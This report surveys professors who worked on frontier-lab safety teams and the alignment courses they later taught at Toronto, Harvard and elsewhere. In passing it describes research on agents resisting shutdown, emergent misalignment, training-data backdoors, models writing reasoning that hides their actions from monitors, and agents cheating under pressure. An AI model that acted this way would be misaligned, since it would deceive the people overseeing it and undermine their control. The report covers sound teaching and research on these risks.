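# What professors brought back to universities from safety roles at frontier AI labs: courses, research questions and networks

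## Which professors held safety roles at AI labs, and on what terms they returned

Since 2022, a small number of professors have taken jobs on the safety teams of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some returned to teaching after a year or two, while others held both jobs at once. The best-documented cases are the computer scientists Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, and Boaz Barak of Harvard. Universities lose many teachers to these companies, so what the returning ones bring back matters to them, such as new courses, research questions or jobs for their students.

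People in the field call such a company a frontier lab. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What a lab's safety team does

A frontier lab's central product is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. A long answer takes a few thousand such picks.

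Engineers train the network by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights a little at each step, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the text predictor into an assistant. No one writes the assistant's behavior as a set of rules, which is a large part of why alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is hard. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025, Aaronson describes the difficulty as one of generalization. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, but it may not continue to behave well in situations unlike any in its training.

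Duvenaud led the Alignment Evaluations team at Anthropic and ran projects there on sabotage and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Grosse works at Anthropic on training data attribution, or finding the training examples that caused a given behavior. His listed interests also include getting reliable information from a model one doesn't fully trust and removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

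OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022 for more abstract work. His field, complexity theory, has theorems such as IP = PSPACE, which shows that a checker with modest computing power can test the claims of an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover by asking it a series of randomized questions. The alignment team wanted to know whether similar results could help a weak but honest judge get the truth from a much stronger AI. Aaronson saw at once that the theorems would be hard to apply, because they cover only statements already in mathematical form, and nobody knows how to put "this AI will be nice" into that form.

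A university group can study all of these problems too, but under different conditions, and the biggest difference is probably access. A lab researcher can inspect the weights and training data of the company's newest model and retrain a variant of it for an experiment. Most academics can only prompt that model, as a paying customer would, and have to study the internals of models whose developers have published the weights, which tend to be weaker models.

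When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI speeds up science and is hollowing out the universities"). A professor doing this research on campus may have to win a grant, buy machines, hire engineers and then wait to use the machines. 爱范儿 also reports that academic labs working alone built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and under 10% in the 2020s.

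Working at a lab means accepting secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the software or the amount of computing power behind their models, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited in Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*. Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto law professor who advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023, said in the University of Toronto podcast series *What Now?* that the public and academics "don't have full visibility into how the technology is working". Labs also work to release dates, and a safety test loses much of its use if it finishes a month after the model ships, whereas a doctoral student may spend five years on one problem. Universities can put openness, reproducibility and the training of students ahead of any product, as Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* urges them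 to do.

### Who went, and who came back

Some professors took a fixed leave and then returned, some held university and lab posts at the same time, and others moved to a lab with little or no documented return so far. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon fits none of these groups because he oversees safety at OpenAI from its board and has never joined its research staff.

| Professor | University | Lab | Safety role | Dates | Terms |
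|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Texas at Austin | OpenAI | Alignment theory, Superalignment team | 2022–24 | Returned after leave |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic | Head of Alignment Evaluations team | 2023–24 | Returned after sabbatical |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI | Technical staff, alignment and safety | Continuing | Dual appointment |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic | Technical staff, training data attribution | By 2023, continuing | Sabbatical, then dual appointment |
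| Aleksander Madry | MIT | OpenAI | Head of Preparedness team | 2023–24 in that role | No documented return |
| Sam Bowman | New York University | Anthropic | Alignment research lead | From 2022 | No documented return |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Head of AI safety and alignment | By 2024 | No documented return |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | OpenAI | Chair of Safety and Security Committee | From 2024 | Board post alongside professorship |

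Aaronson, the clearest case, took a two-year leave to work in what became OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. As his leave was ending, the two men who had recruited him, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and the company was splitting up the team. Aaronson described his terms in a May 2024 blog post, *Openness on OpenAI*. He was a temporary contractor with no equity, and as far as he knew he had signed no agreement that stopped him from criticizing the company. He expected to remain an academic first, though he was open to more sabbaticals or consulting at AI organizations. These terms matter because a professor who owns shares in a lab, or isn't allowed to criticize it, is in a weaker position to teach students about its safety record.

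Duvenaud spent a 2023–24 sabbatical at Anthropic, where he worked on testing the company's models for sabotage, and then returned to Toronto. He now works mainly on what *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the AI safety research training program MATS, calls "civilizational alignment", or how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once machines can do most human work.

Grosse also went to Anthropic on sabbatical, but he kept a job there afterward and is now both an associate professor at Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic. The university's announcement is vague about the year he arrived, though he was publishing with Anthropic by August 2023. Barak likewise describes himself as a Harvard professor and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and his biography gives no start date. "Brought back" doesn't quite fit these two, because they never fully left their universities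 and can carry ideas between lab and campus in either direction at any time.

Arrangements like theirs were common before ChatGPT, when the big corporate labs often let established academics keep a part-time university post and go on teaching, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors told Fortune that dual appointments are as frequent as ever, while Bari, a New York University professor, thought they had declined. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarizes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment data and found that a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs after 2017. But a second job can be anything from a day's consulting to a position at OpenAI, so the finding doesn't settle whether dual appointments have declined.

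The remaining three researchers, Madry, Bowman and Dragan, have no documented return to ordinary university life like Aaronson's and Duvenaud's. Madry left MIT on leave in 2023 to head OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models, and in July 2024 the company moved him to work on AI reasoning. Bowman went to Anthropic for a sabbatical year and stayed. Dragan took charge of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their present terms with their universities are unclear, however, and they could supervise students or give seminars without any announcement, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that they brought nothing back.

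Kolter directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department while chairing a four-person OpenAI committee that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can ask for a delay until the company has put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Kolter may know more than almost any other professor about how a lab decides that a model is safe enough to release, but he can't share that knowledge in his lectures.

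### The hope, and a doubt about it

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that professors who go into industry should bring back to the classroom technical experience and insights they couldn't have got on campus. His remarks appear in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave in droves to join OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"), a July 2026 article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn that credits the reporting to The Information, an American technology publication.

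Gonzalez doubts that the cycle will continue. He expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, and says that if he had industry's computing resources, it would be very hard to get him to give them up and go back to running a group of poorly equipped graduate students. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the dean of Stanford's business school voiced a similar worry two months later, when two of her professors were away for the year.

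The statistics tend to support Gonzalez. In what appears to be the same study of 42,000 researchers, about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in one five years later, according to 爱范儿. Higher pay in industry probably discouraged them from returning. Pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million, while pay for their university counterparts rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers who move permanently publish 65% fewer papers a year, which is a loss to the public.

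Still, most of these people weren't professors who had taken leave to join a safety team. A professor on leave has a university post to return to, and often students, and so should be more likely to return than a young researcher who has resigned.

In the table above, four of the seven people who joined a lab's staff are teaching or hold a university post alongside the lab one, but that doesn't answer Gonzalez. Aaronson, Duvenaud, Grosse and Barak are well known in this connection because they came back or never fully left, so their cases can't show how often professors return. Aaronson and Duvenaud were also back at their universities by 2024, while Gonzalez was talking about colleagues leaving in 2026, and most of their leaves haven't run out yet.

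### Why "brought back" is hard to prove

A professor who starts a course on AI safety after a year at Anthropic might well have started it without leaving campus, because labs hire people who already have the right skills and, usually, some interest in the problem. Grosse, for example, had spent years studying how neural networks learn from their training data before he applied that knowledge to alignment.

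Aaronson returned from two years at OpenAI with plans to recruit students in AI safety, but the job may not have prompted his interest. He wrote in 2024 that he regretted having spent 15 years mostly avoiding the subject of AI's dangers. When a reader asked about the job's influence, he said that his one "monster update" had followed the success of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, and that he wasn't sure his time at the company had changed his overall view of the importance of safety. He did change his mind, he said, about which safety research matters most. He put more weight on tests for dangerous capabilities after November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

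ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months into Aaronson's leave, and many academics turned to AI safety without working for a lab. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited living computer scientists, is a clear example.

It is also possible to underestimate what professors brought back. Much of what a person learns inside a lab is a sense of which problems are worth the effort and which methods fail on large models. This may shape a professor's advice to students for years without appearing in any syllabus. Professors can't discuss some of the rest because it is confidential.

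The questions for each course, research topic or grant are whether it existed before the lab role, whether it first appeared at the company or on campus, and whether it would probably have happened anyway. Old syllabuses and publication lists usually settle the first question, and dated papers and talks usually settle the second, at least where the lab allowed publication. No document can settle the third. The best available evidence is a comparison with professors in the same field who stayed at their universities. If they were starting the same courses and taking up the same problems in the same years, the lab role probably made less difference than one would assume from the professor's biography.

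## Toronto's 2024 alignment course and the spread of such courses

Grosse taught a graduate course on AI alignment at Toronto in the winter of 2024, when he was already publishing with Anthropic. Every earlier course on his University of Toronto *Past Courses* list, which goes back to 2015, is a general machine learning course or a specialist seminar on topics such as how neural networks change as they train. The alignment course appears once, and a year later he was teaching neural networks and deep learning again.

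The course was new and began after Grosse had started his role at Anthropic. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was the reason for the course, and much of what Grosse chose to teach came from outside the company.

### What the course covered

Grosse began by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Most of the harm AI does today, such as loss of privacy or biased decisions, follows directly from what its designers built it to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a single system competent in a broad range of domains, would add risks in fields nobody had designed it for, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare. It might also pursue goals without human oversight. He told students he wasn't sure how well the idea of alignment fitted language models, and that this was one of the questions they would have to work out.

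AGI of the kind he had in mind didn't exist yet, so roughly the first half of the course dealt with idealized models of powerful AI, such as the optimal planner, an imaginary agent that always finds the course of action with the highest expected score for its goal. One consequence of this definition is that, for almost any goal, an optimal planner will stop people from switching it off if it can, because it can't work toward its goal once it is off.

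Another is universal induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It combines the predictions of every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Short programs, which amount to simple explanations, therefore have most of the influence. If a computable process is generating the data, the predictions get steadily closer to the right ones. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce the observed data.

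Combining the planner and the predictor gives AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. AIXI treats every program as a possible world, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

Grosse justified spending half a course on such things by arguing that one can often say precisely how an idealized agent would behave. Real systems will certainly differ from it, but students can then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Researchers still work this way. AIXI is defined as an agent outside its world that sends in actions and receives observations, whereas a real machine runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state exactly the failures commonly blamed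 on this assumption and to prove that they occur. They worked mainly with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

The second half covered practical methods for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside a network produce its behavior, while those working on robust harmlessness try to make models resist jailbreaks. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. Grosse also included social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, because the users of a single model want different things from it.

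This material was awkward to teach because the field had grown up mostly outside universities, and many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. Grosse used conference-style papers where he could. He ran a seminar in which students presented and debated papers on subjects with a solid published literature, such as robustness and interpretability. He lectured on subjects whose ideas nobody had yet organized for AI researchers. He thanked the students in advance for being guinea pigs, since most of the lecture topics had never been part of a course like this.

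Students also did two written homeworks and a final project, according to the University of Toronto (2024) course page. Grosse wanted a graduate course to teach a field's research habits as well as its results, but he admitted that people in alignment were still working those habits out.

### How much of it came from Anthropic

The idealized models plainly didn't come from the company. Solomonoff's and Hutter's theories are decades older than it is, and the people who applied them to AI risk did so mostly in online forums and small nonprofits. Yet the lectures on these models presumably took Grosse the most work, since nobody had organized the material for a machine learning class. Social choice theory, which comes from economics, is older still.

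The connection to Anthropic is easier to see in the second half of the course. Anthropic used "harmless" as a technical term, as in Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. The company was also among the main publishers of interpretability research, and its staff had written on scalable oversight. But all of this work was public, and Peter Henderson did not need a post at Anthropic to put the Bai paper and many of the company's interpretability publications on the reading list for Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025). Learning from human feedback also owes more to OpenAI and DeepMind than to Anthropic, since their researchers published the best-known early paper on it in 2017.

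The job may also have shaped what Grosse said about these papers in class, but there is no record of the discussions. His change of subject is better evidence of the job's influence, since none of his earlier courses was about alignment. However, an existing interest in alignment might have led him both to take the job and to teach the course.

### From five courses to many

Grosse said that, to the best of his knowledge, his was the fifth regular course on alignment at a major university, and three of the other four had started within the previous six months. The number depends on what counts as a course on alignment, but his account matches the recorded dates of such courses reasonably well.

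On November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Princeton course on language models spent a single session on alignment. The slides, Wood-Thomas (2022), *AI Alignment and LLMs*, begin by defining the term and comparing the problem to the story of the genie in the lamp. Less than a year later, universities were offering whole courses on alignment. Hazan's *Teaching* page lists a Princeton seminar on AI safety and alignment in fall 2023, with interpretability and game theory among its topics. Brown (2023), *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, describes a University of Utah course that same semester on how machines can learn what people intend and prefer. Both could plausibly be among Grosse's four. In winter 2024, when Grosse taught his own course, Mila's *Courses and schedules* (2024) listed a seminar by Irina Rish in Montreal on scaling and alignment in large models.

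Professors returning from safety teams probably didn't start this first wave, since Aaronson and Duvenaud hadn't returned yet. Elad Hazan had co-founded Google's AI laboratory in Princeton, but his role there was in research, not safety. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the timing, since a professor who decided in early 2023 to offer a new seminar would usually have taught it that autumn or the following winter.

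Later courses came out of several fields. Scott Niekum's *AI Alignment*, taught at UMass Amherst in spring 2026, opened with behavior cloning (training a machine to copy a demonstrator) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from what the person does), both long-standing topics in robotics. It covered language models from around the middle of the semester, and deception and scalable oversight near the end. At Cornell, Lionel Levine started from mathematics. He wrote lecture notes on mathematics for AI safety, and in December 2023 he gave a talk, *Math (education) for AI safety*, on the premise that many current mathematics majors will become AI engineers.

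Stanford has courses both with and without a professor from a lab. Benjamin Van Roy's course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, is about future systems much smarter than people and leaves out misuse, bias and misinformation. Of these courses, it is closest to the first half of Grosse's because it emphasizes stating ideas formally. One of its readings, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), shows what that can achieve. A machine is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the operator, u. The machine can act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the operator decide. An operator who knows u will allow the action only when u is positive, so deferring is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than the machine could get by deciding alone. If u is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting is worth 1 on average and deferring is worth 5. A machine that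 is unsure what its operator wants therefore has a reason to let the operator switch it off. That reason disappears once the machine is certain, and it weakens if the operator often makes mistakes.

According to his Stanford biography, Van Roy founded DeepMind's first research team in the United States, which worked on reinforcement learning that needs less data, and Google products use the results to adapt language models to human feedback. The biography describes this role in the past tense, but his department's profile lists him as currently leading a DeepMind team. Either way it was a research post, which makes his case closer to Hazan's than to Grosse's.

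Stanford's CS120, by contrast, is an introductory course on current systems, and Max Lamparth gave most of its lectures in the autumn of 2025. Two OpenAI employees spoke as guests about AI and mental health, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke as a guest about jailbreaks (Stanford University, 2025).

Visits like these were common. In March 2025, months before teaching his own safety course, Barak spoke to Henderson's Princeton students about an OpenAI method that trains a model to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. The students could also choose to debate a paper on forecasting rare model behaviors that Grosse had written with Anthropic colleagues. The five-day University of Oxford course *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) had two guest lecturers from Google DeepMind. At UC San Diego, *Safety in Generative AI* (2025) relied partly on a gift from the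 AI company Thinking Machines, which gave students access to its tool for retraining models. A university can therefore get lab knowledge, and some lab resources, without having a professor on a lab's staff.

By 2026 nobody could count alignment courses as neatly as Grosse had. Stanford University's list of AI safety courses includes feedback control and state estimation, engineering subjects much older than language models, so some of the apparent growth is probably relabeling of older courses. But the courses at Princeton, UMass Amherst and Oxford are clearly about alignment, and they show that there has been a real increase since 2023.

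### Who copied whom

The Fields Institute, a mathematics research center in Toronto, offered a graduate course called *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), which Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto taught from September to December. The course lists three sets of lecture notes from similar courses: Grosse's, Levine's and Barak's. This is better evidence that one professor borrowed from another than similar syllabuses are, since those could result from everyone reading the same papers. The course had room for 60 students, in person or online, and was free to those from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities.

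Liokumovich's ten weeks of topics included interpretability and scalable oversight, as Grosse's course had, and a week on mathematical models of agency. Many other topics were new or more mathematical, such as the geometry of a network's internal representations. The list of notes doesn't show which lectures drew on which source. Still, a mathematician preparing a course in 2026 could start from organized material, which Grosse had largely lacked two years earlier.

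Barak seems to have borrowed less from Toronto. In *Call for suggestions* (2025) he asked readers of an online forum what a Harvard safety course should cover, and they pointed him to the courses by Grosse, Hazan, Henderson and Lamparth. He had already told them that he had never managed to teach from someone else's material and wouldn't adopt a curriculum in full. He also turned down a suggestion to include the theory of how a weak agent can trust a stronger one, although it was close to his own research, because he wanted the course to be very empirical.

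The Harvard seminar's head teaching assistant then published a guide for universities that wanted to run their own version. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied that professors or graduate students who wanted to teach one could fill in a form, and that the foundation might help with administrative costs. The teaching assistant mentioned that some conversations with interested people had already begun, but this early interest doesn't establish that any new courses were funded.

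### Would the courses have come anyway?

Most of these courses would probably have existed even without the lab-linked professors. Open Philanthropy was paying for related teaching before any of those professors had a safety course to copy. In *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023), one of two philosophers about to teach a seminar on existential risk and the long-term future thanked the foundation for a course development grant. Teaching material was also available. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released Dan Hendrycks's online course on machine learning safety, and *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* suggested that university faculty might teach it. Hendrycks's later textbook is one of two suggested readings for the Fields course.

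Students also run courses themselves. At MIT, the campus group MAIA runs an eight-week reading group, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), with sections led by teaching assistants and no work outside the weekly meetings. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have put their own lectures online as *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM alignment team*. The videos are a few minutes long, and the announcement ended by inviting viewers to apply for jobs on the team.

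The case for the lab-linked professors' influence is stronger when it comes to which courses other people build on. Two of the three sets of notes on the Fields list are by professors with lab posts, and a funder wanted to see Barak's seminar repeated. Their connections may be part of the reason, since well-known guests attract attention to a course, but both men were also prominent researchers before they joined a lab, and both put their materials online for anyone to use. Levine, who is on the same list, has no known lab post.

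## Harvard's AI safety course, taught by a professor who also works at OpenAI

Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course, CS 2881R, in autumn 2025 while working part-time on OpenAI's alignment team. The course is much better documented than Grosse's in Toronto. Barak and his teaching staff put the schedule, most of the lectures and the students' projects online, and Harvard's official evaluation of the course is also public. These records make it easier to tell which parts of the course depended on his job at OpenAI and which parts any professor could have taught.

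### The entry test

When Barak announced the course, 274 people filled in an interest form. He capped enrollment, partly to keep discussion workable and partly because experiments on language models cost money. Harvard and MIT students who wanted a place had to submit an assignment by August 4, a month before the first lecture. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak asked them to replicate a variant of a published result on "emergent misalignment" and offered to refund up to $40 of their computing costs. The staff selected students based on their assignment score, interest and background. About 65 students took the course.

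The result came from Jan Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned a language model earlier in 2025. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on a small, specialized set of examples. The researchers used 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. Training on this one narrow kind of bad behavior made the model behave worse in general. When the researchers asked it about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave harmful advice or wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

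Betley's group also ran a control with the same insecure code, but in which the user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on this version stayed normal outside programming. So the insecure code alone can't have been the cause, and it seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant deceiving its user.

Barak's applicants followed a later version by Edward Turner and colleagues, who got the same effect in much smaller models with other kinds of data, such as bad medical advice. A student could run this version with a $40 budget. Neither paper came from OpenAI, and a professor without a job at a lab could have set the same test.

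### Lectures and weekly experiments

The class met on 13 Thursdays for almost three hours each. The schedule in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) begins with how companies train language models, then covers jailbreaks, economic effects, interpretability, people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses. Barak described this as a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, a forum post from late September 2025. He knew many of the topics deserved their own course, but wasn't sure he wanted to cover fewer of them in more depth.

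Barak wanted students to keep coming back to measurement and scale. AI researchers have usually managed to improve whatever they could measure, but safety is hard to measure because a model's worst behavior may matter more than its average behavior, and because words like "cheating" are hard to define. On scale, he wanted students to ask whether each problem gets worse as models grow, and whether each remedy works better or worse. Someone at a lab has good reason to think this way, since a more capable model is always on the way, but people outside labs can think this way too.

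Nearly every week a group of about four students also presented a small experiment related to the lecture. For the lecture on training, Barak suggested testing whether a model answers better when told it is a famous person. The experiment starts with the names of 10,000 notable people, and each name *i* has a score P*ᵢ*. A program picks a name with probability proportional to exp(P*ᵢ*), so names with higher scores are more likely to be picked. It puts "You are" and the name before some test questions and checks the model's answers. Then it raises the scores of names that did better than average, lowers the others, and picks again. This is a simple case of policy gradient training, a family of trial-and-error methods that companies use on language models themselves. Here only the 10,000 scores change, not the model, so the experiment needs little enough computing for a class.

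Barak had worried that the groups wouldn't have time to achieve anything, but was pleasantly surprised. He thought the failed attempts were worth presenting too, since researchers usually hear only about the finished product. The presentations earned no credit. Even so, *CS 2881r* (2025), an index of the class's posts on the online forum LessWrong, lists about a dozen write-ups by students. One, from the eighth week, describes a test of whether AI agents under pressure would cheat to avoid failing.

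### Replications and final projects

For the midterm, students replicated a result from one of five papers the staff had suggested, then added a variation of their own, such as a different model or prompt wording. The head teaching assistant thinks universities are a good place to check how robust such results are. Replications were also practical to grade, because reproducing a paper's main graph clearly takes some work and the grader can see at once whether the graph is right.

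The final project could be a longer replication or original research. Most students worked in groups of two to four and produced a poster and a paper of five to ten pages. The staff reimbursed each group about $50 for the midterm and up to $500 for the final project, though most groups spent much less. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) presents 19 of the final projects.

One student project studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. An attacker can create one by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. To find out how many poisoned examples it takes, the students fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model whose weights Meta has published, using 16 different proportions of poisoned examples. They found a sharp threshold, with the backdoor reaching 50% activation when 3.6% of the examples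 were poisoned (95% confidence interval 3.33% to 3.82%). Close to the threshold, identical training data produced a backdoor in some copies and none in others, so a company that trains one copy of a model and finds no backdoor can't conclude that its data is clean. The 3.6% figure probably won't hold for other models or triggers.

Another group tested a claim by Anthropic researchers that models can sometimes detect tampering with their own internal workings. A model processing text represents a concept as a pattern in the numbers it computes. An experimenter can add that pattern artificially, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. The students reproduced the result on the same small Llama model, which detected and named the concept 20% of the time, but this ability came and went with the wording of the prompt. The model was better at judging the strength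 of the added pattern, with up to 70% accuracy. The students concluded that models have a narrow ability to report on their internal states.

A third project studied chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Safety researchers hope to catch bad behavior by reading it. The students ran several experiments on Llama models, including one in which the models played Mafia, a party game where some players have to hide who they are. When concealment helped them compete, models could write reasoning that didn't match what they did. The students called this kind of monitoring "fundamentally brittle", a broad conclusion to draw from a party game and one family of models. But they clearly felt free to criticize a method that the labs rely on.

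Other students studied uses of AI far from the labs' concerns. One project had five models draft civil complaints for people without a lawyer and found that the share of made-up case law ranged from 5% to over 30%.

All these projects could run on models that anyone can download or pay to use. The results show no sign that OpenAI gave the class access to unreleased models.

### What the OpenAI job supplied

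OpenAI's influence is much easier to find in the lectures. On September 25 Barak taught a class on model specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, much of which concerns whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. A company that sells a mathematics tutor can therefore tell the model to stick to mathematics, and a student can't override that instruction, but neither of them can authorize the model to help with a biological weapon.

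One way to get a model to follow a specification is deliberative alignment, the OpenAI method that Barak helped develop and had presented at Princeton that March. Older methods show a model many good and bad answers and expect it to infer the rules. In deliberative alignment, researchers first give a model a request and the relevant part of the specification, and have it reason about the rules before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the researchers keep the best. They then fine-tune the model on those examples with the rules removed from the request, so it learns to recall them itself. Finally, the model trains by trial and error, and a grader with access to the rules rewards answers that comply with them. The method can make a model follow its specification more reliably, but it can't correct errors in the specification.

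The Model Spec and the paper on deliberative alignment are both public, but Barak had the advantage of knowing them from the inside. He admitted that he was "more deeply familiar" with these topics than with others. This advantage also shows in the reading list, where all five papers required before the lecture on training came from AI companies: two from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic. A well-known method from Stanford was only optional reading. The reliance on company papers is partly unavoidable, because the companies do most of the large-scale training and wrote the main papers about it.

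Barak also provided credits for OpenAI's models, which one student mentioned gratefully in the course evaluation. It isn't clear whether OpenAI donated the credits, as Thinking Machines did with its tool at UC San Diego.

The guest speakers are probably the clearest benefit of the job. Ten of them appear on the schedule, at five of the 13 meetings.

| Date in 2025 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
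| September 18 | Jailbreaks and security | Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
| October 2 | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| October 23 | Scheming and deception by models | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| October 30 | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| November 6 | Interpretability | Bowen Baker and Leo Gao (OpenAI), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) |

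Eight of the ten came from frontier labs, with four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which are independent, although Redwood has done research with Anthropic and Apollo has tested models for OpenAI.

The schedule leaves out at least one guest speaker. In September, Barak listed Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, among his confirmed speakers, and a student later mentioned METR when describing the guests. Becker brings the total to eleven. A second economist may also have spoken, since another student praised "the economists' presentations".

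A little over a third of the guests came from OpenAI, which is not extreme for a course taught by an OpenAI employee. Their distribution across subjects is more of a problem. Students could compare researchers from three rival labs on interpretability, but for content policies and the economy, the only scheduled guest on each was an OpenAI employee. The company's commercial interests may well differ from the public's on both subjects. For example, OpenAI's chief economist has more reason than an outside economist to speak gently about job losses.

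### The conflict of interest

Barak told students about his OpenAI post in a notice on the course page, under the heading "potential conflict of interest". He wrote that the course would discuss models from several companies, and he encouraged students to use several in their own work. Anyone who had a problem with the arrangement could contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He also wrote that he would count the course as a great success if its graduates went to work on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

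A few weeks into the semester, he wrote more frankly in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was trying to keep the course from having only an OpenAI perspective, but found this hard because "it is easier for me to get speakers from OpenAI". He wasn't sure how well he was handling it and expected the students to tell him at the end of the semester.

One reader was surprised because other AI safety programs had found plenty of good speakers by writing to strangers. Barak replied by naming seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. He said that people at OpenAI accepted his invitations more often and that he had a better idea of which ones would suit the class. He wanted each lecture to build on what students had already seen, so he didn't want visitors to give their standard talks.

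This is a reasonable defense of each invitation, but a professor who makes every choice this way will still end up with a course that leans toward his own company. The notice dealt mainly with favoritism among AI companies. It didn't address the possibility that people at all of them share assumptions an outsider would question, such as that safety research inside a lab makes it acceptable to build more powerful models there.

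Students in the course could also have influenced OpenAI. During the class on model specifications, groups of students wrote their own, and the exercise ran so long that Barak postponed that week's student experiment and moved his material on catastrophic risks to October 16. He called the discussion fascinating and said that some of it might inform his thinking about future changes to the Model Spec. There is no record that a student's idea reached the document, though few classes have a teacher who could propose one. Barak also said that it was good to get out of the "SF bubble" and talk with students of engineering, science and law.

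### What the students thought

At the end of the semester, 44 of the 65 students filled in at least part of the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). They rated most items on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Item | Course mean | Department mean | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 4.43 | 3.99 | 35 |
| Materials | 4.41 | 4.13 | 34 |
| Assignments | 4.19 | 3.79 | 32 |
| Feedback on students' work | 3.59 | 3.68 | 32 |
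| Instructor overall | 4.55 | 4.40 | 29 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 4.04 | 4.27 | 24 |

These results are good, but weaker on feedback and accessibility. One student wrote that Barak had seemed "checked-out" from about mid-semester and that a teaching fellow had done most of the work. His second job at OpenAI could explain this, and the accessibility score fits that explanation, but professors with only one job get the same complaint. Other students described relaxed, interesting conversations in his office hours.

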